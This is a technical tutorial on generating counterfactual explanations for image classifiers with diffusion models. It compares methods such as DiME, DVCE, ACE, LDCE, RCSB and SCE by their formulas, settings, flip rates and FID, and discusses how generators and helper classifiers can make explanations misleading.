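Retraining the generator for each classifier takes time and makes the classifiers harder to compare. If two classifiers have separately trained generators, differences between their counterfactuals could come from either the classifiers or the generators. Joshi and colleagues used the same generator for both hair-colour classifiers, so the rise in gender changes from 17% to 43% must have come from the classifiers.

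## Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in small steps. A developer can use the classifier under study to steer those steps, so the same diffusion model works with any number of classifiers without being retrained.

### Adding and removing noise

To train the model, a program mixes clean images with random noise. At step $t$ the mixture is

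$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. A network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and the step number. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step it uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image $\mu_\theta$, then adds a little new noise with variance $\Sigma_\theta$.

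To edit a photograph, the program adds noise only up to an intermediate step and removes it from there. The layout of the scene mostly survives, while the model redraws the finer details. Guidance pushes each step towards the target class $y$ by shifting the cleaner image:

$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

where $p(y\mid x_t)$ is the classifier's probability for that class and $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the noisy image.

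This formula doesn't work well with an ordinary classifier, which is trained on clean images and gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. Training a second classifier on noisy images would help, but the edited images would then explain that classifier instead of the original. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this formula with an ordinary classifier on photographs of celebrities. Only 19.7% of the edited faces got the target label when the classifier's gradient on the noisy images guided the edits. Adding and removing noise without any guidance changed the label of 8.6%.

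Rearranging the first formula gives a quick estimate of the clean image, which the classifier can label instead:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise. Suppose that $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, so the image has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. A pixel value of 0.5 with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts −0.9 for the noise, the estimate is (−0.2 + 0.54)/0.8 = 0.425, which is off by 0.075. With much more noise, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.04$, the same mistake in the prediction would put the pixel off by 0.49. The estimate is therefore most useful when the edit starts from a moderate amount of noise.

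### Finishing the picture before classifying it

DiME, a method by Jeanneret and colleagues, removes all the noise from a copy of the image before each classification instead of using this estimate. For faces of 128 × 128 pixels and a schedule of 200 steps, it works as follows.

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60.
2. Run the classifier on a clean version of the image. In the first round, this is the original photograph.
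3. Compute the gradient of a loss that combines the target class's score with a perceptual distance from the original.
4. Use this gradient to guide one denoising step.
5. Denoise a copy of the result completely, without guidance, to get the next clean version, and return to step 2.

If the label hasn't changed by the end of denoising, DiME starts again with the classifier's weight raised from 8 to 10, and then to 15 if that fails too.

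One attempt takes 60 guided steps plus 1,770 steps (59 + 58 + … + 1) for the clean copies, or 1,830 in total. Tracing a gradient back through dozens of these steps would need too much memory, so DiME instead divides the clean copy's gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, as if the first formula connected the clean copy directly to the noisy image.

DiME changed the label of 97.9% of the faces. A variant that used the original photograph's gradient at every step changed only 70.0%, because that gradient doesn't account for the changes already made. Jeanneret and colleagues also varied the two main settings. The FID scores are comparable only within each setting.

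| Setting | Value | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weight | 8 | 80.1% | 22.9 |
| | 10 | 88.0% | 23.3 |
| | 15 | 97.7% | 25.9 |
| Start step | 50 | 92.4% | 20.2 |
| | 60 | 97.9% | 20.9 |
| | 70 | 99.7% | 23.2 |

Raising either setting changes more of the classifier's labels but makes the images less realistic. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that too much guidance adds patterns that the diffusion model doesn't treat as noise, so it turns them into artefacts. These artefacts may also affect the classifier, so some of the extra label changes could come from adversarial perturbations.

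DiME's settings also don't transfer well. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie ran DiME with its default settings on 256 × 256 pixel images of faces, and it changed only 41% of the labels. Increasing the guidance raised this to 97%. For 512 × 256 pixel driving scenes, they started from step 45 instead of 60 to improve the images, and could not change much more than 90% of the labels.

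### One setting for every photograph

DVCE, the diffusion method of Augustin and colleagues, was designed to avoid this retuning. It starts at step 100 of a 200-step schedule and uses the quick estimate of the clean image. Let $a$ be the gradient of the target class's log-probability, and $b$ the gradient of the L1 distance between the estimate and the original photograph. DVCE combines them as

$$g=C_c\frac{a}{\|a\|_2}-C_d\frac{b}{\|b\|_2},\qquad \mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\|\mu_\theta\|_2\,g$$

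with $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$.

Dividing each gradient by its length gives these weights the same relative effect on every picture. Suppose $b$ has a length of 40 for two photographs, while $a$ has a length of 2 for one and 50 for the other. With fixed weights on the raw gradients, the classifier would have 25 times as much influence on the second photograph. After the division, the classifier's push has a size of 0.1 and the pull towards the original has a size of 0.15 for both photographs. The factor $\|\mu_\theta\|_2$ scales the combined push to the size of the pixel values.

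Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method that uses the same diffusion model but doesn't normalise the gradients. None of the six weight combinations they tried for Blended Diffusion worked for every image. In one example, they edited an image of a lynx towards "cheetah" with a classifier weight of 10. Distance weights of 100, 500 and 1,000 gave cheetah probabilities of 0.67, 0.38 and 0.77, so the probability didn't consistently rise or fall with the distance weight. DVCE reached 0.99 with its usual setting.

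For CEM, normalising the combined gradient was better because it preserved the balance between the terms of a fixed objective. DVCE has no fixed objective to minimise, and normalising its two gradients separately keeps the balance between them the same at every step.

The drawback is that DVCE keeps guiding the image toward the target class after the label has changed. As the target's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient of its logarithm typically shrinks about 50-fold, so ordinary guidance would weaken. DVCE rescales the gradient to full length at every step, so its final images tend to show more of the new class than changing the label requires. Saving the intermediate estimates and checking when the label first changes would help identify the excess.

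Augustin and colleagues chose the start step and distance weight by comparing examples. When they changed a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, starting a quarter of the way into the noise schedule gave a probability of only 0.76 for the Egyptian cat class, compared with 0.99 from halfway. Starting at three quarters also gave 0.99, but starting halfway better balanced closeness to the original image, realism and visible class features.

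They then asked 20 researchers to judge counterfactuals for 44 changes of class. They also computed FID on about 10,000 images. For this, they changed each picture to a class from a separate group and compared the results with real photographs of that group. The unedited pictures scored 41.5, so a method couldn't score well by leaving them unchanged.

| Method | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle | FID | Average confidence |
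|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% | 17.6 | 0.932 |
| L1.5 search | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% | 25.6 | 0.945 |
| Blended Diffusion | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% | 27.9 | 0.825 |

DVCE had the best FID, but participants more often called Blended Diffusion's images realistic. Some of those images showed no features of the target class. In one example, Blended Diffusion was meant to change a siamang into a gorilla but left the image essentially unchanged. 80% of participants called the result realistic, while only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features.

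The comparison with the L1.5 search is somewhat uneven because Augustin and colleagues gave that search a radius of 150, three times its standard value for ImageNet, which raises the classifier's confidence but also produces more artefacts. They applied all three methods to the same robust classifier, so the results don't test the extra step that DVCE needs for ordinary classifiers.

### Help from a robust classifier

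With an ordinary classifier, DVCE's guidance hardly changes the picture, even when the classifier labels the clean estimate. Augustin and colleagues therefore also compute the gradient of a robust classifier. If the two gradients differ by more than 30°, they move the robust one to the nearest direction within 30° of the ordinary one. They call this step a cone projection because the permitted directions form a cone. A small enough step in the new direction normally raises the ordinary classifier's score.

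Two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles. In that case, the new direction is

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,r=0.87\,v+0.5\,r$$

where $v$ is the ordinary gradient's direction and $r$ the robust one's. The ordinary classifier contributes 75% of the squared length and the robust one 25%.

These shares don't show how much each classifier contributes to the visible change. The diffusion model may remove most of the ordinary gradient's faint pattern as noise, while the robust gradient adds shapes that survive. Augustin and colleagues' test of different angles fits this explanation. Many images showed no features of the new class at angles of 15° or less, where the robust share is at most 7%, but every image showed some at 30° or more.

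In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues removed the ordinary classifier and guided the edits with the robust one alone. In their examples, the images looked much the same as DVCE's. Augustin and colleagues had found that replacing the robust classifier with another changed the images no more than a new random seed did. The robust classifier could still be responsible for the edits, because different robust classifiers may push towards similar features. When DVCE is used on an ordinary classifier, a useful check is to run it again with only the robust classifier, since features that appear in both images may have nothing to do with the classifier under study.

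Later tests of DVCE on the same ordinary network, a ResNet-50, gave mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues measured a flip rate of 99.6% on a sample of 10,000 ImageNet images. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) retuned DVCE's guidance for changes between zebras and sorrel horses, but only 57.8% of the images received the target label. The rate was about 99% for two pairs of cat classes. A single setting is a good starting point but still needs checking on the classes of interest.

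### Filtering an attack through the diffusion model

ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced after DiME, doesn't need a robust classifier. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but in each round it adds a little noise to the image and removes it with the diffusion model before running the classifier. It then follows the gradient back to the pixels. Most faint perturbations don't survive this filter, so the attack has to make larger changes that do.

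For small faces, the filter adds noise up to step 5 of a shortened 50-step schedule, and the attack takes 50 rounds. The short schedule makes it practical to compute gradients through the whole filter. A penalty on L1 or L2 distance keeps the image close to the original. L2 allows more widespread changes than L1, which suits attributes such as age.

The filter can also alter things that don't matter to the classifier, such as hair when the classifier detects smiles. ACE therefore compares the result with the original, enlarges the areas that differ most and turns them into a mask. It then adds noise to the picture and denoises it again, at each step replacing everything outside the mask with an equally noisy version of the original. The final picture matches the original outside the mask and blends smoothly into the edited part.

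On small faces, this changed more than 99% of the labels. But when Jeanneret and colleagues cleaned up the attacked images with the full schedule and no mask, the flip rate for smiles fell from nearly 100% to 93.4%. They expected a drop because the attack had used the shortened schedule. Some changes apparently worked only with that version of the filter, so it is worth rechecking the label after a clean-up with a different number of steps.

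ACE did less well on ImageNet. It changed 47% of the labels with an L1 penalty and 81% with an L2 penalty when turning zebras into sorrels and vice versa. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that the classifier also uses the scene around the animal. Schrodi and colleagues report that ACE often leaves ImageNet pictures almost untouched, which makes it hard to identify the important features.

### Editing a compressed version of the image

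LDCE, the method of Schrodi and colleagues, applies diffusion to the latent code of an autoencoder. It first adds noise to the photograph's code. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean code, decodes it into an image, and computes the gradients of the classifier's loss and of the distance from the original.

To keep the edit realistic, LDCE removes parts of the classifier's gradient. Its diffusion model can predict noise with or without information about the target class, and the difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the diffusion model would move the image towards that class. LDCE sets the classifier's gradient to zero at every position in the code where the angle between the gradient and this direction exceeds a threshold. The direction only determines which parts of the gradient LDCE keeps, whereas DVCE's robust classifier contributes directly to the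 edit.

The filter would let some of the gradient through even if the classifier and the diffusion model had nothing in common. In the version that uses text descriptions of the classes, each position in the code holds four numbers. Two random directions in four dimensions lie within 50° of each other about 12% of the time and within 90° half the time.

The filter improved realism but reduced the number of successful changes. On ImageNet, the text version's FID fell from 38.0 to 21.0, while its flip rate fell from 98.5% to 84.4%. For the version trained on ImageNet classes, FID fell from 21.7 to 14.0 and the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress part of the classifier's signal. They recommend trying several random seeds, because a feature missing from one image may appear in another.

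They tuned the other settings by hand on a few examples from each collection. The table gives the values for the text version.

| Setting | ImageNet | Faces | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start step | 191 | 160 | 250 | 191 |
| Classifier weight | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Distance weight | 1.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Largest permitted angle | 50° | 90° | 45° | 45° |

The classifier weight varies little, but faces need almost three times the distance weight of ImageNet photographs. LDCE's main advantage is that its text version uses Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, so it needs no generator trained on the classifier's data. This version produced counterfactuals for classifiers of pets and flowers without further training. LDCE can distort faces and bodies, and its faults are worse in crowded scenes. Schrodi and colleagues also warn that general diffusion models may do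 poorly on specialised images such as medical scans.

Sobieski and colleagues object to using such a broad generator. Stable Diffusion was trained on about five billion images and an ImageNet classifier on about one million, so an edit could contain features that the classifier never encountered in training. Its response to them might be poor evidence of how it handles familiar pictures. This is a good reason to use a generator trained on the classifier's own data for explaining ordinary decisions. The broader range could be useful for finding inputs that might cause trouble after deployment.

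### Restricting the edit to one region

When an edit changes a bird's head, its feathers and the branch beneath it, the viewer can't tell which change affected the classifier's decision. Sobieski and colleagues therefore choose a region in advance and leave everything else untouched. Their method, RCSB, uses a model related to diffusion models and trained to turn pictures with missing parts directly into complete ones. The area around the region stays free of noise throughout, so the classifier's gradients are more useful than they would be on a picture full of noise.

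RCSB can choose the region automatically, using a heat map that scores each pixel by its importance to the original label. It adds up the scores within small squares and selects the highest-scoring squares until they cover a chosen share of the picture. Without this grouping, the selected pixels would be too scattered to form a recognisable part. Alternatively, a program can find objects named in a text prompt, or a person can paint the region by hand.

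RCSB then mixes noise into the region and fills it in over 100 steps. At each step, it computes the classifier's gradient from an estimate of the finished picture. It smooths the gradient with Adam, a standard update rule that averages over recent steps, and divides the result by the length of the first smoothed gradient. It has no distance penalty, but starting about 60% of the way into the noise schedule preserves some of the original content, and the region limits where the image can change.

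Sobieski and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet-50. Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by FID.

| Method | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, L2 | 81.0%, 67.7 | 95.0%, 74.1 | 97.0%, 107.3 |
| LDCE, ImageNet version | 88.0%, 84.2 | 100%, 71.0 | 99.0%, 102.7 |
| DVCE | 57.8%, 33.1 | 99.0%, 46.9 | 98.5%, 46.6 |
| RCSB, 30% of the picture | 99.7%, 13.0 | 100%, 30.2 | 100%, 41.1 |
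| RCSB, 10% of the picture | 94.7%, 8.0 | 100%, 17.2 | 100%, 23.0 |
| RCSB, random regions of 10–20% | 87.6%, 6.7 | 96.6%, 9.0 | 96.9%, 12.4 |

RCSB's flip rates are impressive, but its FID scores overstate its lead in realism. FID compares the edited images with the originals, so a method scores better when it leaves most pixels unchanged. Random regions score best, and Sobieski and colleagues explain that the fill often leaves much of such a region unchanged. Small samples also tend to make FID worse. The figures for ACE and LDCE come from earlier work, and their flip rates are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 images, while RCSB's results use around 2,000 per pair.

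RCSB can change most labels by editing a randomly chosen part of the picture, so success in one region is weak evidence that the region was important to the original decision. If only a cat's paws change and the label becomes "tiger", the new paws must have caused the change, but the classifier may not have relied on the old ones to recognise the cat. In one photograph, changing either the paws or the snout was enough to change the label. Comparing several regions of equal size would be more informative, particularly if some require a much smaller change than others.

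The size of the region also affects how well RCSB works. Its generator learned to fill gaps covering 20–30% of a picture, and its output began to worsen at about 40%. For the best-looking results, Sobieski and colleagues recommend regions covering 10–15% of the picture, squares of 8–16 pixels, a guidance weight of 2–3 and a start between 30% and 60% of the noise schedule. On zebras and sorrels, the flip rate ranged from 86.0% to 98.4%, depending on which of 11 heat-map methods was used.

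### Pruning the gradient without a robust helper

Luu and colleagues also choose the region first, but make the edit in Stable Diffusion's latent space. They use Score-CAM, a heat map that shows how parts of the image affect a class score, and select the area that scores above 0.5 for the original class. They then adjust the decoder and the background's code for 500 steps so that the decoded image reproduces the background accurately.

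Each round of the attack adds a little noise to the code and removes it, then decodes the image and computes the classifier's gradient. The method sets the gradient to zero outside the region before updating the code. This pruning makes the label change more slowly, so the attack runs for more rounds and builds up a larger change within the region. This makes the edit visible without a robust classifier.

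With a heat-map threshold of 0.5, the method changed the labels of all 100 random images after about 40 rounds, and confidence was high after about 60. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made the edited regions smaller and lowered the share of changed labels to 95%. On ResNet-50, the method changed 98.5% of labels between zebras and sorrels, compared with 81% for ACE.

The diffusion model also receives a text prompt naming the target class, so some of the new stripes on a horse may come from the word "zebra" instead of the classifier. Augustin and colleagues raised this concern about generators that have their own class information. Starting with little noise limits the prompt's effect in each round, but the effect may build up over many rounds. Running the same number of rounds with the prompt but without the classifier's gradient would show how much the prompt contributes.

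### Choosing a method

Running times are hard to compare because the researchers used different hardware and image sizes. Sobieski and colleagues counted how many times each method runs its networks, and Luu and colleagues timed three methods. The table combines their figures with Jeanneret and colleagues' estimate for DiME.

| Method | Diffusion network runs | Classifier runs | Seconds per image |
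|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | about 1,800 | not given | not given |
| ACE | 520 | 25 | 184 |
| Luu and colleagues' method | not given | not given | 150 |
| DVCE | 200 | 1,600, plus 1,600 for the robust helper | 52 |
| LDCE | 191 | 191 | not given |
| RCSB | 100 | 100 | not given |

DVCE runs its classifiers many times because it averages over 16 altered copies of the image at each step. The diffusion network is much larger than the classifiers, so running it usually takes most of the time. Schrodi and colleagues report that LDCE is 34% faster than DVCE.

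RCSB is the best choice when someone is interested in a particular part of the picture or needs to know exactly where the edit is. It is less suitable for features spread over the whole scene, such as lighting. DVCE can change the whole scene, but it requires a robust classifier for the same kind of images, and also the control run without the ordinary classifier. If there is no robust classifier, LDCE is the easiest to apply to a new collection of everyday photographs. For specialised images, training a diffusion model on unlabelled examples and using it with DiME or ACE is probably safer than using a general one.

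All of these methods need the classifier's gradients. Sobieski and colleagues describe several others. TIME (2024) uses Stable Diffusion to explain classifiers without access to their internals, so it suits models that a developer can only query. DiG-IN (2024) also produces images on which two classifiers disagree, which helps in comparing models before replacing one with another. FastDiME generates diffusion counterfactuals faster, for studying shortcuts.

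### Tuning the guidance

It is best to begin with an unguided run, which sets the classifier weight to zero and keeps the start step and random noise the same. This run shows what the diffusion model changes by itself, and any difference between its image and the guided one comes from the guidance. If the unguided run already alters a person's identity or replaces the background, the start step is too high. If the label still doesn't change under strong guidance, the start step may be too low.

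The next step is to raise the classifier weight until most labels change, and then the distance weight until unrelated parts of the picture stay the same. Weights from different methods aren't comparable, because only some methods normalise their gradients. As with CEM, the test images should be separate from those used for tuning. Running each image with several random seeds helps distinguish features that the guidance adds repeatedly from those that appear by chance because of the noise.

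| Setting | Values used | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start step, as a share of the noise schedule | ACE on small faces 10%, DiME 30%, DVCE 50%, RCSB 30–60% | The label stays the same, or only fine texture changes | The background, pose or identity changes |
| Classifier weight | DVCE 0.1, RCSB 1.5–3, DiME 8–15 | Few or no features of the new class, and low confidence | Harsh colours, repeated textures and other artefacts |
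| Distance weight | DVCE 0.15, LDCE 0.3–3.5 | Objects unrelated to the label change | The picture barely changes, and the target's probability stays low |
| Mask, as a share of the picture | RCSB 10–30% | The label stays the same, or new features look cramped | Several features change at once, and large fills look unrealistic |
| Angle of DVCE's cone | 30° | No visible features of the new class | The robust helper determines more of the edit |
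| Largest angle in LDCE's filter | 45–90° | The filter blocks the classifier's signal, and fewer labels change | Blurred or unrealistic images |

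## Realistic counterfactuals that misreport the classifier

Good tuning can make a counterfactual image convincing without making it an accurate account of what the classifier responds to. In an example from Sobieski and colleagues, an earlier method edited a photograph of a jay until a classifier labelled it "bulbul". The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Someone who knows birds will probably attribute the new label to the feathers, and Sobieski and colleagues warn that such images invite confirmation bias. The change to the caption could also have caused the new label, and viewers are less likely to suspect the caption when the bird looks more natural.

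### Bumps among realistic images

A generator restricts the search to realistic images, but a classifier's score can vary unevenly among those too. Suppose a network gives a face a score of 0.30 for "smiling", and the label changes at 0.50. Widening the mouth in four small steps raises the score to 0.38, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.62. Warming the skin tone in four equally small steps changes the score to 0.40, 0.52, 0.40 and back to 0.30. Changing the label takes three steps of widening but only two of warming, so a search for the smallest change returns the face with slightly warmer skin. The picture is realistic and the label has changed, but the network does not generally associate warm skin with smiles.

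*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) calls such images on-manifold adversarial examples and finds them by searching an approximation of the natural-image manifold. It also concludes that robustness to them is essentially the same as generalisation to new images. The classifier is making ordinary mistakes on images that might have appeared in a test set, so a more accurate classifier should make fewer of them. A search for the nearest label change will still tend to find the mistakes that remain.

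*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a bank's classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A counterfactual implies that working more hours would have changed the bank's decision, but working even more hours changes it back. A reader would naturally take the counterfactual to mean "the more hours, the better", which is wrong for this classifier.

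### The generator's habits

As the tests of hair colour and gender showed, a generator can change features together because they occur together in its training images. If smiling people in those images often wear make-up, the generator may add make-up along with a smile, and the viewer will think the classifier relies on both.

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) tested classifiers on edited faces. Wearing make-up doesn't change a person's hairstyle, but make-up is correlated with some hairstyles in the generator's latent space, so editing one can alter the other. The paper therefore cautions against treating its edits as evidence of causation.

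A generator's training data can also keep a counterfactual from showing a feature the classifier uses. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built a layer of named attributes into a diffusion model trained on CelebA. When they tried to add beards to women, the label changed in only 1.3% of cases, because CelebA has very few bearded women and the model mostly left the faces beardless. A latent version of DVCE changed 74.8% of the labels, but its beards looked pasted on and unnatural. When the target was "male", the new model removed make-up but kept long hair, since CelebA includes men with long hair.

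Oueslati and colleagues present this as respect for the training data, which is reasonable when the aim is to generate plausible faces. But it is a fault when checking a classifier, because the 1.3% reflects who appears in CelebA, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that a beard on a woman makes no difference to the label.

Testing hypotheses from counterfactuals on unedited photographs is one way to separate the classifier's behavior from the generator's, because the generator can't influence the result. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of ACE's counterfactuals from "young" to "old" included a frown, so they tried a real frown, and it changed the label. The counterfactuals for "smiling" pointed to high cheekbones, and red make-up on the cheeks could raise the classifier's confidence.

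### Signals hidden in texture

Sometimes the visible edit is not what changes the label. The best-known evidence that generators can hide information comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), which studied a system with no classifier. The system, CycleGAN, was a pair of generators trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to turn maps into photographs. One of the training losses penalized differences between a photograph and the version produced by converting it to a map and back.

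The first generator stored details of the photograph in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, so the reconstruction could include details that a map normally leaves out. In one photograph, a white roof had black dots on it. The map showed only plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. Adding random noise of about 3 grey levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

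Chu and colleagues could also make the second generator produce almost any photograph by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map. They conclude that the training is a continual adversarial attack, in which the first generator learns to produce the patterns and the second becomes increasingly sensitive to them. When they added a tree to a photograph, the generated map changed far beyond the tree's position, so a difference image would not have reliably shown what had changed.

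Progressive Exaggeration uses a similar loss, which trains its generator to recover the original face after changing the score and changing it back. Such a generator could remove a visible smile but still encode it in the texture. No published test shows that this method does so, but Mirror-CFE's generator learned to change labels with invisible noise when Chowdhury and colleagues trained it with an ordinary closeness penalty. The risk is greatest when one loss rewards realism and another rewards the new label. The generator can then make a plausible visible edit to satisfy the realism loss and add a hidden pattern to produce the new label, and viewers will attribute the new label to the visible edit.

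### Features from a helper

DVCE needs a second, robust classifier because an ordinary classifier's gradient barely changes the image. Schrodi and colleagues report that the robust classifier confounds DVCE's explanations. In about 98% of the cases they measured, the angle between the two classifiers' gradients was more than 60°, so most of the visible change can't be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone.

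Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, included an untrained network with random weights among the classifiers they explained. With the robust helper switched on, the edits still looked meaningful, although the untrained network had learned nothing about any class. The network never assigned the target label to the edited images, so a validity check would have rejected them. An ordinary trained classifier is more likely to assign the target label to images with the helper's features, and a viewer then can't tell from the image where those features came from.

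The same thing can happen with medical images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) edited photographs of the retina to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease. When an ordinary classifier guided the method, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. With the cone projection the lesions were clear, but the robust classifier alone produced images that were almost as good. The diffusion model removed lesions even under the ordinary classifier's weak guidance, perhaps because it tends to redraw an eye as healthy. A doctor who saw only the final images could attribute both the added lesions and the removed ones to the ordinary classifier.

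Using a text-trained diffusion model to generate counterfactuals can hide features that the classifier relies on. LDCE keeps the classifier's gradient only where it roughly agrees with the diffusion model's guidance toward the target class. Suppose a classifier recognises Granny Smith apples partly by a watermark, while the diffusion model associates the name only with green fruit. The filter may then block the part of the gradient that would draw the watermark, so the counterfactual shows a convincing green apple without revealing that the classifier also uses the watermark.

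### Searching on a smoothed copy

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that existing methods overemphasize image quality and small changes. They consider a poor-quality image that clearly shows the features a classifier uses more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), combines a diffusion model with three other mechanisms.

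The first is a smoothed copy of the classifier, intended to remove the bumps. In the face example, averaging each score with its two neighbours on either side lowers the peak for skin tone from 0.52 to 0.38, so warming the skin no longer changes the label. The same averaging leaves the middle score for mouth width at 0.46, because the scores for mouth width rise steadily. Averaging over all nearby images would take too long, so SCE trains a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, a process called distillation. The training includes adversarial images, softened labels, and blends of pairs of images. The copy's internal functions also have fewer sharp corners.

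The second mechanism restores the original picture outside the edited area. ACE does this once, after its search, and this may undo a change the new label depended on. SCE does it after every step, so its search covers only pictures in which a limited area has changed. A penalty on the L1 distance also discourages scattered changes.

The third is a set of locks that force later counterfactuals to differ from earlier ones. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second must leave it in place and might remove the hat instead. SCE applies the locks both to the pixels and in a latent space, then groups and ranks the results by comparing them with counterfactuals for the whole dataset.

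Each search follows the smoothed copy's gradient through the diffusion model. After every step, SCE checks the image with the original classifier and stops early if the label has changed, but some searches run out of steps without changing it. The smoothed copy that guides the search is still a helper, but it learned from the classifier's own outputs rather than from independent labels, so it probably represents the classifier better than DVCE's robust network does. However, its training on adversarial images may also have removed some patterns that the original uses.

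### Five measures and a planted tag

Bender and colleagues measure the flip rate and five other properties. All except gain count only the images whose label changed.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial rate | Share of flips that also flip a separately distilled copy of the classifier | 20 of 80 flips: 25% |
| Dominant rate | How often the counterfactuals change the stronger of two features, divided by how often that feature prevails over the other in the classifier | 40% divided by 80%: 50% |
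| Sparsity | 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the other attributes to the largest change | 0.2 and 0.8: 75% |
| Diversity | 1 minus the cosine similarity of the changes in two counterfactuals | Same direction: 0%; right angles: 100% |
| Gain | Share of the classifier's errors that retraining with the counterfactuals removes | Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%: 50% |

The copy of the classifier used for the non-adversarial rate starts from different random weights, so an image edit that exploits a quirk of the original's weights should fail to change the copy's prediction.

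The methods were tested on a known shortcut, a mark resembling a copyright tag that was added to the bottom right corner of CelebA faces so that it appeared mostly with one of the two labels, smiling or not smiling. A ResNet-18 was then fine-tuned to detect smiles. The usable yield is the share of all attempted images that flip both the classifier and the copy, calculated by multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate.

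| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Usable yield | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 74.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 86.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 70.0% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.7% | 72.5% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

DiME produces fewer usable images than ACE, even though its flip rate is far higher and nearly matches SCE's. About 78 of every 100 DiME images flip only the original network's prediction, so most of DiME's successes depend on that network's particular weights.

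### Where SCE does not lead

The usable yield varies widely across the six tests. "Square" is a set of artificial images in which the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square but learns to rely on the background. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples selected so that the hospital they came from predicts whether they are malignant.

| Test | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
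| Smiles, no tag | 97.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Blond hair | 41.0% | 59.0% | 39.2% | 89.0% |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 19.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 94.0% |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 32.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Square | 3.4% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 96.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 16.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.0% |

SCE ranks last of the four methods on plain smiles. It flipped 81.0% of the labels, and 92.6% of those flips transferred, compared with 99.0% and 98.0% for ACE. All four methods handle smiles fairly well, and Bender and colleagues observe that the task becomes harder as the two classes move further apart. The smoothed copy seems to help little with an easy change like a smile, at least by this measure.

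SCE's lead also shrinks on the vision transformer, where it flipped only 66.5% of the labels, and on the tissue samples, where it flipped only 53.0%. DiME flipped 90.0% and 93.0% in the same tests, though fewer than half of its flips transferred in either. FastDiME beat SCE by about five points on the dominant rate in the ResNet-18 tag test.

Bender and colleagues rank SCE first for the non-adversarial rate in five of the six tests. On Square, ACE scored higher, at 100% against 96.1%, but it changed only 3.4% of the labels. Because a method can score well on this measure while rarely changing the label, it is worth reporting the usable yield too.

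To see which parts of SCE matter, they removed one mechanism at a time and repeated the Square test.

| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| No smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
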